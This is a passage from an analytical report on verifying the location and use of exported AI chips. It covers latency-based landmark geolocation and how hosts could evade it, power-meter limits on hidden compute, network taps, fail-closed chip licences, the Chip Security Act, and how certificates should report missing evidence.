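Alpay and Alpay discarded one of the 169 devices that got a response because it reported a physically impossible time for its registered location. The other 168 gave an estimated location for the B200 that was 44 km from its claimed data centre, and they rejected all 11 false sites. The 79 km circle around the nearest device is a firmer result than the estimate. A V100 test with 167 devices also rejected all 11 false sites, but the circle around its nearest device was 298 km.

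One landmark close to the machine is therefore more useful than many distant ones. The B200 results are also easier to check, because RIPE Atlas stores them publicly under a number that Alpay and Alpay put in the certificate. Anyone can look up the original times, and neither the host nor the tenant can edit them.

### How the region grows

The verifier keeps only the area inside all the circles. If the host blocks a landmark, the verifier loses a circle, so the remaining area stays the same or grows, and it still contains the machine's true location.

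Suppose the regulator has three landmarks in Kuala Lumpur. They normally get answers after 0.79, 3 and 12 milliseconds. The longer times are due to indirect routes.

| What the operator does | Fastest answer | Radius | Does this rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all three at once | 0.79 ms | 79 km | Yes |
| Blocks the fastest landmark | 3 ms | 300 km | Yes |
| Blocks the two fastest | 12 ms | 1,200 km | Yes |
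| Answers all three 20 ms late | 20.79 ms | 2,079 km | No |
| Blocks all three | None | No limit | No |

The Sofia results show that a small delay can make a real test unreliable. An extra 32 milliseconds on every answer would have widened every circle by 3,200 km, and the test would no longer have rejected New York. With an extra 132 milliseconds, it would have accepted Sydney and every other false site on the list.

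Closing the port might not have ended the B200 test, because a closed port often sends back a refusal, and a landmark can time a refusal just as well as an acceptance. A firewall that dropped every request without replying would have ended the test.

A landmark's failure to get a response is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many honestly run networks ignore pings. In the Sofia test, 18 of 48 landmarks produced no measurement even though the tenant wanted the test to succeed. Alpay and Alpay's certificate records whether each landmark got a response, so a verifier can see these failures if whoever compiled the certificate listed every landmark they tried. But the regulator should give more weight to whether at least one nearby landmark it trusts received a fast answer.

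The last good answer keeps some value after the host starts blocking, because the chips need time to travel. If they were within r₀ of the landmark and can move at a speed v, then after a time t they are within

r(t) = r₀ + vt

If the circle starts with a radius of 79 km and grows at an airliner's speed of 900 km/h, it reaches Hainan after about two hours. A round trip would take a little over four hours, even without loading or installation. If valid answers from the same chips arrive before and after a gap of 3 hours 50 minutes, as in the earlier power cut, the chips can't have been taken to Hainan and back, but they could have been taken to any building in Malaysia.

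A slow answer, or none at all, doesn't show that the chips are in China. It also doesn't show that they aren't.

### Delays that move the machine on the map

Extra delay can do more harm when the verifier estimates a position than when it only sets an outer limit on the machine's distance from each landmark. Many services that locate internet users assume that a longer delay usually means a greater distance, and look for the point that best fits all the delays. Suppose a machine is 500 km from landmark A and 1,500 km from landmark B. If it answers A 10 milliseconds late, it seems to be 1,500 km from both, and the estimated position moves. If the verifier draws the outer limits as circles instead, the delay only enlarges the circle around A, which still contains the machine.

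Gill, Ganjali and colleagues (2010) studied forged locations in *Dude, where's that IP?*. An adversary had to trade the accuracy of the forged position against the risk of detection when the location method used only network delays. Methods that also used information about the network's routes did worse, because they gave the adversary more to manipulate. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2017) made the forgeries more precise in *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation*. Their adversaries could appear more than 15,000 km from their true position, and in some cases within 100 km of their chosen location.

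These findings cast much more doubt on estimated positions, such as the 44 km figure for the B200, than on the 79 km circle. Alpay and Alpay cite Gill and colleagues and use delays mainly to reject false claims, which they consider the easier job.

A host can also make a delay look shorter by predicting the landmark's request and sending the reply before the request arrives. The landmark can prevent this by putting a nonce in each request.

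### Counterfeit landmarks

The circles are only as reliable as the landmarks. When the machine starts the measurement, it sends a message to a landmark's internet address, but the host's equipment routes that message. The operator can set up a computer in the next rack, give it the landmark's address inside the private network, and let it reply. A server in Hainan would then appear to be a fraction of a millisecond away from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur.

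An ordinary ping reply doesn't prove who sent it, so a computer in the next rack can impersonate the landmark. To expose the impersonation, the landmark must use a secret key to sign its reply to a fresh random number. The computer in the next rack can't produce that signature, and if it requests one from the real landmark, the delay reveals the distance.

A landmark can also be genuine but registered in the wrong place, as one device in the B200 test probably was. Alpay and Alpay handled this by looking for the location that agreed with the most devices, which works when errors are rare. But an operator who hosted several devices could register them all at the Malaysian building and keep them beside smuggled chips. The regulator would do better to run a few of its own landmarks in guarded places than to rely on a hundred run by strangers.

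### Relays

A relay can mislead even an honest landmark. The operator could move the H200s to Hainan and leave an old computer in the licensed building, connected to the same internet address. When a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a query, the old computer replies within a millisecond.

A relay can't hide the distance if only the chip can answer the test's question, because the relay would have to forward the question to Hainan and wait for the reply, which adds about 19 milliseconds over fibre.

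In the B200 test it could have done so. A server's operating system or network equipment replies to a connection request with a short standard message, without involving the GPU. The 79 km circle therefore locates whatever answered at that internet address.

Alpay and Alpay recognise that relays defeat network measurements, but say that the fingerprint "closes that gap" because a relay can't reproduce the delay map of the enrolled chip. This would be true if the map were part of the timed reply. In their certificate it isn't. They measure the map in one program and the location in another, and compute a separate hash for the location evidence:

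C_loc = H(host ‖ created ‖ E)

E lists the landmarks and their response times, and "created" is when somebody made the record. Alpay and Alpay point out that changing this evidence does not change the GPU's summary S. This separation makes the certificate easier to check, but it also allows the two parts to come from different machines.

The operator doesn't have to forge anything. It runs the delay-map probe on the H200s in Hainan, has the old computer in Malaysia answer the landmarks, and submits both results. Both are genuine, since the map comes from the enrolled chips and the short delays come from the licensed building. A stored copy of the map would also work, as explained earlier.

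### Tying the chip to the timed reply

The fingerprint could defeat a relay only if the landmark sent an unpredictable challenge and the answer depended on both that challenge and the enrolled chip's physical peculiarities. The landmark would also have to time the arrival of that answer, not of an earlier message.

Tee and Happel's race meets the first two conditions if nobody can predict or simulate its results. But one run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a landmark that timed the whole exchange could only place the machine within 290,000 km, more than seven times the Earth's circumference. Alpay and Alpay's full sweep is hardly better, at about 2.5 seconds.

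The landmark could subtract the usual running time, but an error of 1 millisecond in that time would move the limit by 100 km. If the operator ran the race 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds gained would be enough to hide 2,900 km. Ruling out Hainan without any assumption about running time would require the race and the journey together to take less than 19 milliseconds, which means a race more than 150 times as fast as the one Tee and Happel tested.

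A chip with a secret key can avoid the problem by doing the slow work before and after the timed part. Brands and Chaum described how in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993):

1. The chip picks a list of random bits and commits to them, which means that it sends a scrambled version it can't change later.
2. The landmark sends one random bit at a time. The chip combines each with the next bit on its list and replies at once, and the landmark times every reply.
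3. The chip reveals its list and signs a record of all the bits it received and sent.

A relay in Malaysia that answers without waiting for the chip has to guess each bit, and each guess is right half the time. With 20 bits, its chance of getting through is about one in a million. The relay could try to learn the chip's bits in advance by sending it invented questions, but the chip would sign those questions, and they wouldn't match the ones the landmark sent.

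This works because the chip can keep its random bits secret from the operator. A fingerprint gives the chip no such secret, since the operator can run the same fingerprinting program as often as it likes. Alpay and Alpay use a fingerprint to avoid needing a vendor key, so their scheme lacks the secret that makes a fast reply hard to relay. With a vendor key, the scheme would depend on nobody having extracted the key.

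### Who opens the firewall?

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using landmarks together with a key in the chip. Any such scheme needs the owner's help, because data centres normally block unknown outside computers from reaching their GPU servers, to keep attackers from probing open ports.

The server can contact a landmark first, and the landmark then sends the random challenge and times the reply. The owner's firewall then has to allow only outgoing traffic to a few known addresses, rather than leave a port open to 169 outside machines. This makes it easier for an honest owner to cooperate, but the owner can still delete the firewall rule at any time.

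NVIDIA's location software, Fleet Intelligence, also depends on the operator's cooperation. The version NVIDIA presented in 2025 was optional, and it could report on customers' GPUs but not change how they operated. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. NVIDIA would also have no technical means of switching off a chip that turned up in the wrong country.

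The service became generally available in May 2026, and customers have since become less free to refuse it. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. Enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else, and NVIDIA didn't automatically receive every user's location data. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced the wider requirement for neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States.

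The operator in Malaysia would probably fall under this rule. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the service can cryptographically check only Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the service would depend heavily on honest reporting by software on the operator's own computer. TecnoAndroid also says that NVIDIA hasn't set a date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations.

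The operator could also agree to the software and later block its connection. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. NVIDIA has commercial power over neoclouds because official partners get preferred access to scarce chips. This gives companies that want to keep buying a strong reason to stay connected, but it doesn't give one to a shell company that buys a single shipment to smuggle it.

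NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering whether to make such checks compulsory for exported chips. The original bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

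The Act then became part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already included it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people who said the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had approved it for the final package, with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released or passed the package, so the Act wasn't law and its final wording wasn't public.

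A detailed version from June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. The options include location checks through a trusted landmark, regular on-site audits, and regular declarations by a US company that controls the chips or by another organisation the Commerce Secretary considers reliable. Signal delays are therefore not compulsory. The Secretary could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

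The June text also covers a host that blocks the check. The 2025 bill would have required licence holders to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. If a landmark merely stopped getting answers, that might not have met the standard. Under the June text, the Commerce Department "may" require a report whenever a mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for checking and repair, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination. If it did, unexplained silence would trigger a report, but the department could leave this duty out of its final rule.

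Nothing in the Act would make a chip fail-closed, meaning that it stops working when a required answer is missing, so an H200 that lost contact with its landmark would keep running. One clause of the June text bars reading the Act as directing the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause, which doesn't prohibit chipmakers from building them. Another clause leaves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws intact.

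This makes the Act easier for buyers to accept, and a network fault wouldn't shut down an honest data centre. But an operator who blocks the landmarks loses no computing power until people decide to respond.

Supporters argue that location checks would let the United States export more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without them, export officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let smuggling continue. Recent events partly support this. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 17 November the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. But the stated concern was Chinese companies' use of computing power in those countries, which a location check can't detect because the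 chips are where they should be.

According to Eastland, an industry group that includes NVIDIA had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. The B200 result shows that delay can be used to roughly locate a chip when the host cooperates. The objection is stronger for uncooperative hosts, since Alpay and Alpay didn't test any.

Cost is harder to judge. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the government would spend $12 million from 2026 to 2031, not counting what companies would pay to build and run the checks. The money would cover ten extra employees to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. CBO doesn't list following up failed location checks among their tasks.

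## What can evidence from outside the machine restore?

An electricity meter on the server's supply cable keeps recording when the operator cuts the power, refuses a probe or blocks a landmark. The operator can stop the meter from sending its readings, but the meter stores them until an inspector collects them. Baker and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check their instruments on site while the facility's owner supervises.

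### Was the machine really off?

In the earlier power-cut example, the regulator had no valid answer for 3 hours 50 minutes and had to allow for up to 31 hidden chip-hours. Suppose a meter that the operator can't alter shows that the server drew no power from 02:05 to 05:30. The eight H200s can't have done any work in that server during the outage, so only the five minutes before it and the 20 minutes after it remain unexplained, a total of a little over three chip-hours.

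The meter has to cover every supply, so inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, as Baker and colleagues point out. Because the meter only measures power through a cable, it would still read zero if the operator carried the H200s to another building and ran them there. The regulator therefore needs evidence that nobody removed the chips.

### How much work can a running machine hide?

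A meter is much less informative when the machine is on. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a power reading leaves room for. They describe the power that a chip draws at time t as

P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t)

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as idling and cooling. The verifier sees only the total power, P, and can't work out F from it because the host controls r. On an Nvidia A100, an operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The operations that took the least energy multiplied 8-bit zeros, and those that took the most used 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible.

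Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is honest and that the declared work really ran. The host can still cheat by running the declared work as cheaply as possible. The verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest version of that work, and the host spends the difference on hidden operations. These also have to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The most hidden work that the reading can't rule out is therefore

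β = the smaller of [h(r_hi − r_lo) + ΔP₀/F_max] / r_cov and (1 − h)γ

β is a share of the operations the chip could do in the declared number format, and h is the share the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between r_lo and r_hi of energy, and each hidden one uses at least r_cov. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about the rest of the power draw, F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden format.

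In the main case, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the verifier has confirmed this. Each declared operation then uses 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a hidden 8-bit operation uses at least 0.51, and ΔP₀ is 41.2 watts. The A100 runs 8-bit work twice as fast, so γ is 2. The worst case for the verifier is when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The host could then run hidden 8-bit work at double speed for the remaining 58% of the time, which gives β = 1.16, and the meter readings would not be enough to rule out any of this hidden work.

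That figure is an upper limit, since perhaps no real program can meet all the favourable conditions at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built an attack. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, the cheating run used as much energy as an honest one while hiding work equal to 41% of capacity. They conclude that power data alone only weakly limit hidden computing.

More information helps, and each row below adds to the one above.

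| What the verifier also knows | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much as two AI workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little as a cold one | 0.059 |

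The improvement to 0.34 depends on knowing the host's clock speed, and no method of observing that speed from outside is ready for use. Without it, the limit stays at about 1. The next row is more realistic than it may look, because the figure of 0.51 picojoules is the energy used to multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. Parts of a real language model use at least 2.53 picojoules. Putting that figure into the formula without rerunning the declared work gives a limit of about 0.40, which still allows a lot of hidden work.

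The formula also shows why "idle" is a weaker claim than "off". When h is zero, uncertainty about idle power alone could hide work equal to 26% of capacity, or 5% if each unit of work draws the higher amount of power.

If a host refuses probes, the regulator can't safely assume that the declared work ran. On the A100 figures, a host that declared 42% utilisation but ran none of the declared work could keep the chip fully occupied with 8-bit work the whole time without exceeding the permitted energy. The regulator therefore still needs the machine's cooperation to interpret the meter's readings, which the meter was meant to avoid.

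If the same shares applied to the eight H200s in Malaysia, Kimpson and colleagues' attack could hide the equivalent of about 2,360 of the 5,760 chip-hours in a month. Meeting every condition in the table would reduce the upper limit to about 340. But the measurements were of A100s and came from a counter inside the GPU, not an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for several chips behind one meter, and a building's meter would also pick up cooling and losses in the power supply. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters could measure a whole data centre, but precise readings for each chip might require redesigning the servers.

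### Seals, cameras and guards

A power reading doesn't show whether the operator opened the server during the outage. A camera facing the rack could show that nobody touched the server, if the camera had its own battery and the operator couldn't edit the recording. A seal on the server's case needs no power and gives similar evidence, because anyone who opens the case should have to break the seal.

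Cameras and seals, together with a first inspection, can also support the claim that the chips stayed in the licensed building. Signal delays can't establish this, and blocking the landmarks has no effect on a seal. But the regulator has to assume that nobody can forge the seal or fool the camera.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers that assumption too risky when the host is a powerful state. This working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a system that could be added to existing AI chips under an agreement between rival countries. Physical security is a prerequisite, so the verifier has to continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, how its own instruments are wired, and what happens around the perimeter. Inspectors check seals and components at random, but the design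 never relies on a seal, a fingerprint or a signing key alone, because the verifier can't know everything the other state can do.

The guards and inspectors can watch a door, which is much easier than examining the inside of an AI chip. But the operator has to accept a permanent foreign presence in its building, and both sides have to worry about bribery. Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who keep watch on each other. This might be reasonable for a data centre with 100,000 chips, but for one server in Malaysia the guards would soon cost more than the chips.

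### Recording the traffic

The central instrument in Cankaya's design is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use such devices. In this case the traffic contains customers' messages and trade secrets, so the verifier receives only hashes of it:

1. The tap hashes everything that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside world.
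2. The hashes go to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter, which is little more than fused glass, gives the operator the same signal, so it can check that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly, and lists which hashes belong to which work.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching traffic into a few isolated computers inside its own building.
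5. These computers compare the traffic with the hashes, repeat the AI model's calculations and check whether the work was allowed. They release a result only if the computers trusted by each side agree.

The tap provides evidence for periods when the machine gives no answers. Suppose the operator ignores every GPU probe between 22:00 and 06:00, as in the earlier example of selective refusal. The tap still records hashes of the traffic all night, and in the morning the verifier can demand the traffic behind any of them. An operator that can't produce matching data fails the check. It might blame a broken disk, but it can't claim that the request never arrived.

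Random checks can cover a great deal of work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

The operator can still unplug the tap or stop the hashes on their way out. The verifier then again receives nothing, but guards can go to the cable and find out why. Cankaya also raises the idea of having the tap sign a running summary of all its hashes. If the operator dropped some, the next summary to arrive would reveal the loss.

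The design is meant to catch a host that tries to cheat secretly, and it can't stop one that openly throws the inspectors out. A tap at the edge of a group of servers captures little of a training job that runs entirely inside the group until somebody moves the result out. Monitoring training requires a larger perimeter or taps on the much faster connections between the chips, which would be harder and more expensive.

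One optional addition is to wipe the machines from time to time by filling all their memory with random data. Inspectors can count the memory modules and unplug the network cables, which closes the loopholes that software alone left open. Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the built-in disks. The chips can't earn money during that time, but a hidden training run would lose its progress.

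Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these are targets rather than estimates. Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya asks engineers to find mistakes in the draft.

### A declaration can be correct and still incomplete

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. The operator in Malaysia could truthfully declare eight H200s and a chatbot but still have an undeclared server in the basement. Baker and colleagues build their scheme around this difference and divide verification into four tasks.

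| What could be wrong | In the Malaysian example | Outside evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration is false | The server didn't run the declared chatbot | Repeating random parts of the work on trusted computers |
| The declaration is true, but the work breaks the rules | The chatbot lacks a required approval | Testing the declared model |
| It omits some use of declared chips | The eight chips train another model at night | Network taps or power meters |
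| It omits some chips | There is a server in the basement | Tracking chips from the factory, and inspections |

A cheater needs only one way through, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest row. In case any one method fails, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which should eventually be able to cover all four rows by itself. One layer uses security features in the chips, and two use outside devices (network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters). The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

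The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's security might let the host forge its signed reports, but it wouldn't change a power reading or stop an engineer from talking. Such flaws are common. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies.

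People are also harder to silence than machines because large projects involve so many of them. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to an office controlled by the verifier, where they can talk safely. Every visit should last the same amount of time so that the employer can't tell who had something to report. Still, a government could give the work to a small, loyal group, and AI may reduce the number of people the work requires.

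Baker and colleagues published the scheme in 2025 as a research plan. They expect hosts to be able to get around the technical layers until those layers are much further developed. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### Machines and connections that nobody declared

No probe on a declared machine can reveal the server in the basement, however good the fingerprint or the record of heartbeats.

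The most direct remedy is to track chips from the factory to their destruction. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample, perhaps exempting people who own only a few chips. The sample has to come from a list that starts at the factory, because a chip missing from the list can't be selected. This would work best for future chips. For the millions already sold, the verifier would have to reconstruct where they went, which Epoch AI's figures suggest would be difficult.

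Other evidence can narrow the search for a hidden machine. IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear facility with its plans, including during construction, so that nobody can add a secret room. Inspectors could do the same in a data centre. Satellite images and suppliers' records might reveal a separate building, but a data centre can also be underground or look like something else. Training spread over many small sites would be even harder to find. These methods can provide evidence that a hidden machine exists but can't rule one out, so the verifier has to judge how likely a machine of a given size would be to escape notice.

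An undeclared connection causes a similar problem for network taps. A host could send data past the tap by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya recommends filters and jamming, and considers it much more realistic to keep hidden connections below a few kilobits per second than to remove them.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the host wants to move. At one kilobit per second, copying a 70-gigabyte AI model would take almost 18 years. But the same connection could carry about 20 words of English per second, enough for a conversation with a forbidden model already inside.

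### A chip that stops without permission

Every remedy so far lets the machine continue working while the verifier investigates. A fail-closed licence reverses this, because the chip stops unless somebody regularly approves its use. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains how the thousands of security blocks mentioned earlier would do this. Each works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a nonce.
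2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, who holds a secret signing key.
3. If the authoriser approves, it returns a licence signed for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the allowance rises by a fixed amount.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

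That part can be very simple, such as sending data left or right, as long as the chip can't calculate correctly without it.

The host could cheat the usage meter discussed earlier by switching off the chip before it saved its total. With licences, a power cut erases the host's allowance, and an old licence won't restore it because the block has generated a new nonce. Blocking the network also stops the chip once the allowance runs out. If each licence covers one day of full use, and the authoriser issues only one at a time, the eight H200s could do at most 192 chip-hours of work after the last approval. This limit holds even if the authoriser doesn't know why the operator has gone silent.

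A host that refuses a probe loses its compute only if the authoriser requires a pass before issuing the next licence. A licence by itself limits how much the chip does, not what it does or where. The allowance falls with use, not time, so an idle chip can save it for later if the power stays on. Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips and on what grounds. Baker and colleagues suggest linking licences to signed records of the work a chip has done.

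If an attacker bypasses the blocks, the chip can run forever without a licence. The verifier may then be worse off, because it will take an unlicensed chip's silence to mean the chip has stopped. Petrie tries to prevent this by making the attacker defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. An attacker might still find a flaw common to all the blocks, confuse them with sudden voltage changes, or discover a way to calculate that avoids them. Petrie therefore recommends combining several designs on each chip.

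One of these designs uses no cryptography, in case somebody learns to break the signatures. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After 100 licences, an attacker might know half the bits and could guess the missing 25 in a typical licence. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying every combination would take about a year. Petrie plans for roughly one licence a month, but every restart also requires one. A host that kept cutting the power could collect the secret bits much sooner unless the authoriser limited restarts.

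Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Protection against a state is a more ambitious goal. The design may therefore do little against someone willing to spend a large sum to unlock only eight chips.

An attacker may also steal the authoriser's signing key, which would unlock every chip that accepts it. If somebody destroyed all copies of the key, those chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign.

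These dangers explain much of the opposition to kill switches. The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't let the Commerce Secretary require them. A network failure could shut down an honest data centre. Petrie would make licences last for days and, in an emergency, send them by satellite or carry them in on a storage device. Longer licences protect honest users from outages, but they also give a dishonest host more time to work after it stops communicating.

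The authoriser's power is a harder problem. A government that could switch off another country's chips might do so in a trade dispute, even if nobody had broken the agreement. Requiring several parties to approve every licence protects against theft of a key, but it may let one of them block a licence the others want to grant. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the host's own chips approve the licences and the verifier monitors those chips. The verifier would know how many licences the host had issued but couldn't refuse one. This removes the threat of a foreign shutdown, but it also removes the penalty for failing a probe.

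None of this would affect the H200s already in Malaysia, because the blocks have to be part of the chip. Replacing existing chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Contracts and rights of access

A contract can make missing answers costly to the operator without new hardware. The customer in the Malaysian example could agree to pay only for time between two valid answers no more than ten minutes apart. If the power fails, the customer doesn't have to prove that the operator did anything wrong, because it owes nothing for unverified time.

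Withholding payment may not deter cheating, however. At $2 per chip-hour, the eight chips cost $11,520 a month. If the operator secretly rents them to somebody else for eight hours every night, the first customer withholds $3,840. But the second customer pays the same amount, so the operator loses nothing. The contract also needs a penalty, or a deposit that the operator forfeits after too many missing answers. Honest operators will then charge more, because power cuts can make them miss answers too.

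An export regulator doesn't pay the operator, but it can make regular answers a condition of the licence and refuse to approve more chips if the answers stop. Like NVIDIA's leverage over its partners, this works only on a company that wants more chips. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and the loss of shared benefits among the possible responses to a serious violation by a state. These measures also hurt the countries that impose them, so the hope is that the threat will be enough.

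Legal penalties give the host a reason to answer, but to find out what happened while a server was silent, the verifier needs a right of access, agreed before the chips are delivered. The agreement should state who may enter the building, how soon after a missed answer they may do so, and whether they may open the server and copy its logs. A foreign regulator will usually also need the Malaysian government's consent. If inspectors have to negotiate all this after the server goes silent, the operator has time to undo any tampering.

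The agreement also has to settle who is responsible, since the operator and its customer might blame each other for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, which they can be expected to notice before a foreign verifier does. If one of them should have known about a violation and didn't report it, that would be evidence that it was involved.

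## How should a certificate state what it does not show?

A right of access helps the regulator only if the regulator knows which hours to investigate, and a certificate that lists only passed tests doesn't show which hours those are. In the location part of their certificate, Alpay and Alpay record whether each landmark got a reply, but the GPU part has no matching entry for probes that the host refused to run.

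### What a certificate has to contain

A certificate should first state its exact claims, because evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. For example, "the H200s are in Malaysia" sounds like "something at this internet address is in Malaysia", but an old computer left behind in the licensed building can make the second claim true even when the H200s are in another country.

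A certificate also has to identify the chips by their enrolment records and give the start and end of the period it covers. The date of a signature isn't enough. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, warns that a device may sign a value long after generating it. A nonce in the signed message doesn't solve this unless the measurement depended on the nonce.

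The next two items are the counts of challenges sent and answered, taken from the verifier's own log, and the longest gap. The counts alone can mislead. Suppose the regulator sends 720 hourly challenges in a 30-day month and gets 691 answers, or 96%.

- If the 29 misses are scattered, they leave 29 gaps of two hours each, or 58 hours in all. On eight chips that is 464 chip-hours.
- If they come in runs of 14, 9 and 6, they leave gaps of 15, 10 and 7 hours. That is only 32 hours, or 256 chip-hours, but one of the gaps is long enough to open a server and work on it.

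Which record is worse depends on the claim, because the scattered misses leave more room for hidden computing and the long gap leaves more room for tampering. Both records would get the same score of "96% verified".

The certificate should also list the verifier's assumptions about the host, with a reason to believe each one. A company checking its own servers for hackers can reasonably assume that no relay answered, but a regulator who assumes this would rule out, without evidence, one of the operator's easiest ways to cheat.

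Finally, each claim needs its own verdict.

### Three verdicts

A claim is *supported* when, under the stated assumptions, the evidence would be unlikely if the claim were false. It is *contradicted* when the evidence would be unlikely if the claim were true. Otherwise the verdict is *no evidence*, which covers cases where no answer came or the answer concerned a different claim.

Having only two verdicts would lead to absurd results, although it would be simpler. Suppose the server is silent for 15 hours, and one claim says that the chips stayed in Malaysia during that time while another says that at least one chip left. A verifier would have to certify both claims if it counted silence as support, or reject both if it counted silence as contradiction, even though exactly one of them is true.

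If a certificate reports "no evidence" as "supported", the operator can turn any failure into a pass by withholding the answer. If it reports "no evidence" as "contradicted", anyone who can cut the operator's network cable, including a competitor, can make the operator look like a smuggler.

A regulator that penalises missed answers as a procedural violation needs a separate claim about them, such as "every challenge received a valid answer in time". The regulator can use its own log to show when that claim is false.

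When readers combine claims, the combined claim is contradicted if any part is contradicted, and supported only if every part is supported. Otherwise the verdict is "no evidence". A licence that requires the right chips, in the right building, doing only the declared work therefore gets "no evidence" even if the chips' identity is certain.

### What the internet standards do with missing evidence

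In the IETF's architecture (RFC 9334), a device produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a "relying party" decides what to do with the result. In Malaysia, the regulator is both the verifier and the relying party.

By default, the relying party doesn't believe that the device complies. A laptop that sends no evidence gets no access to the company network, and nobody has to find out why it sent none. This works because the laptop's user wants that access. The operator in Malaysia already has the chips, so the regulator's disbelief has no consequences for it unless a contract, a licence or a fail-closed chip requires valid answers.

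A second standard, RFC 9711, defines the Entity Attestation Token, a common format for the claims themselves. The IETF included several claims that would help after a power cut: the number of times a device has started, the seconds since the last start, and the device's location with its age, since the device may have determined its position hours earlier. The format records the result of comparing software with its expected state as success, failure, not run or absent, so that a missing test can be distinguished from a failed one.

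But none of these claims is mandatory, so an operator who controls the software that writes the token could leave out an awkward restart count. A token can contain the word "absent" only if someone sends it, so when the server sends nothing, the regulator has to record that no token arrived.

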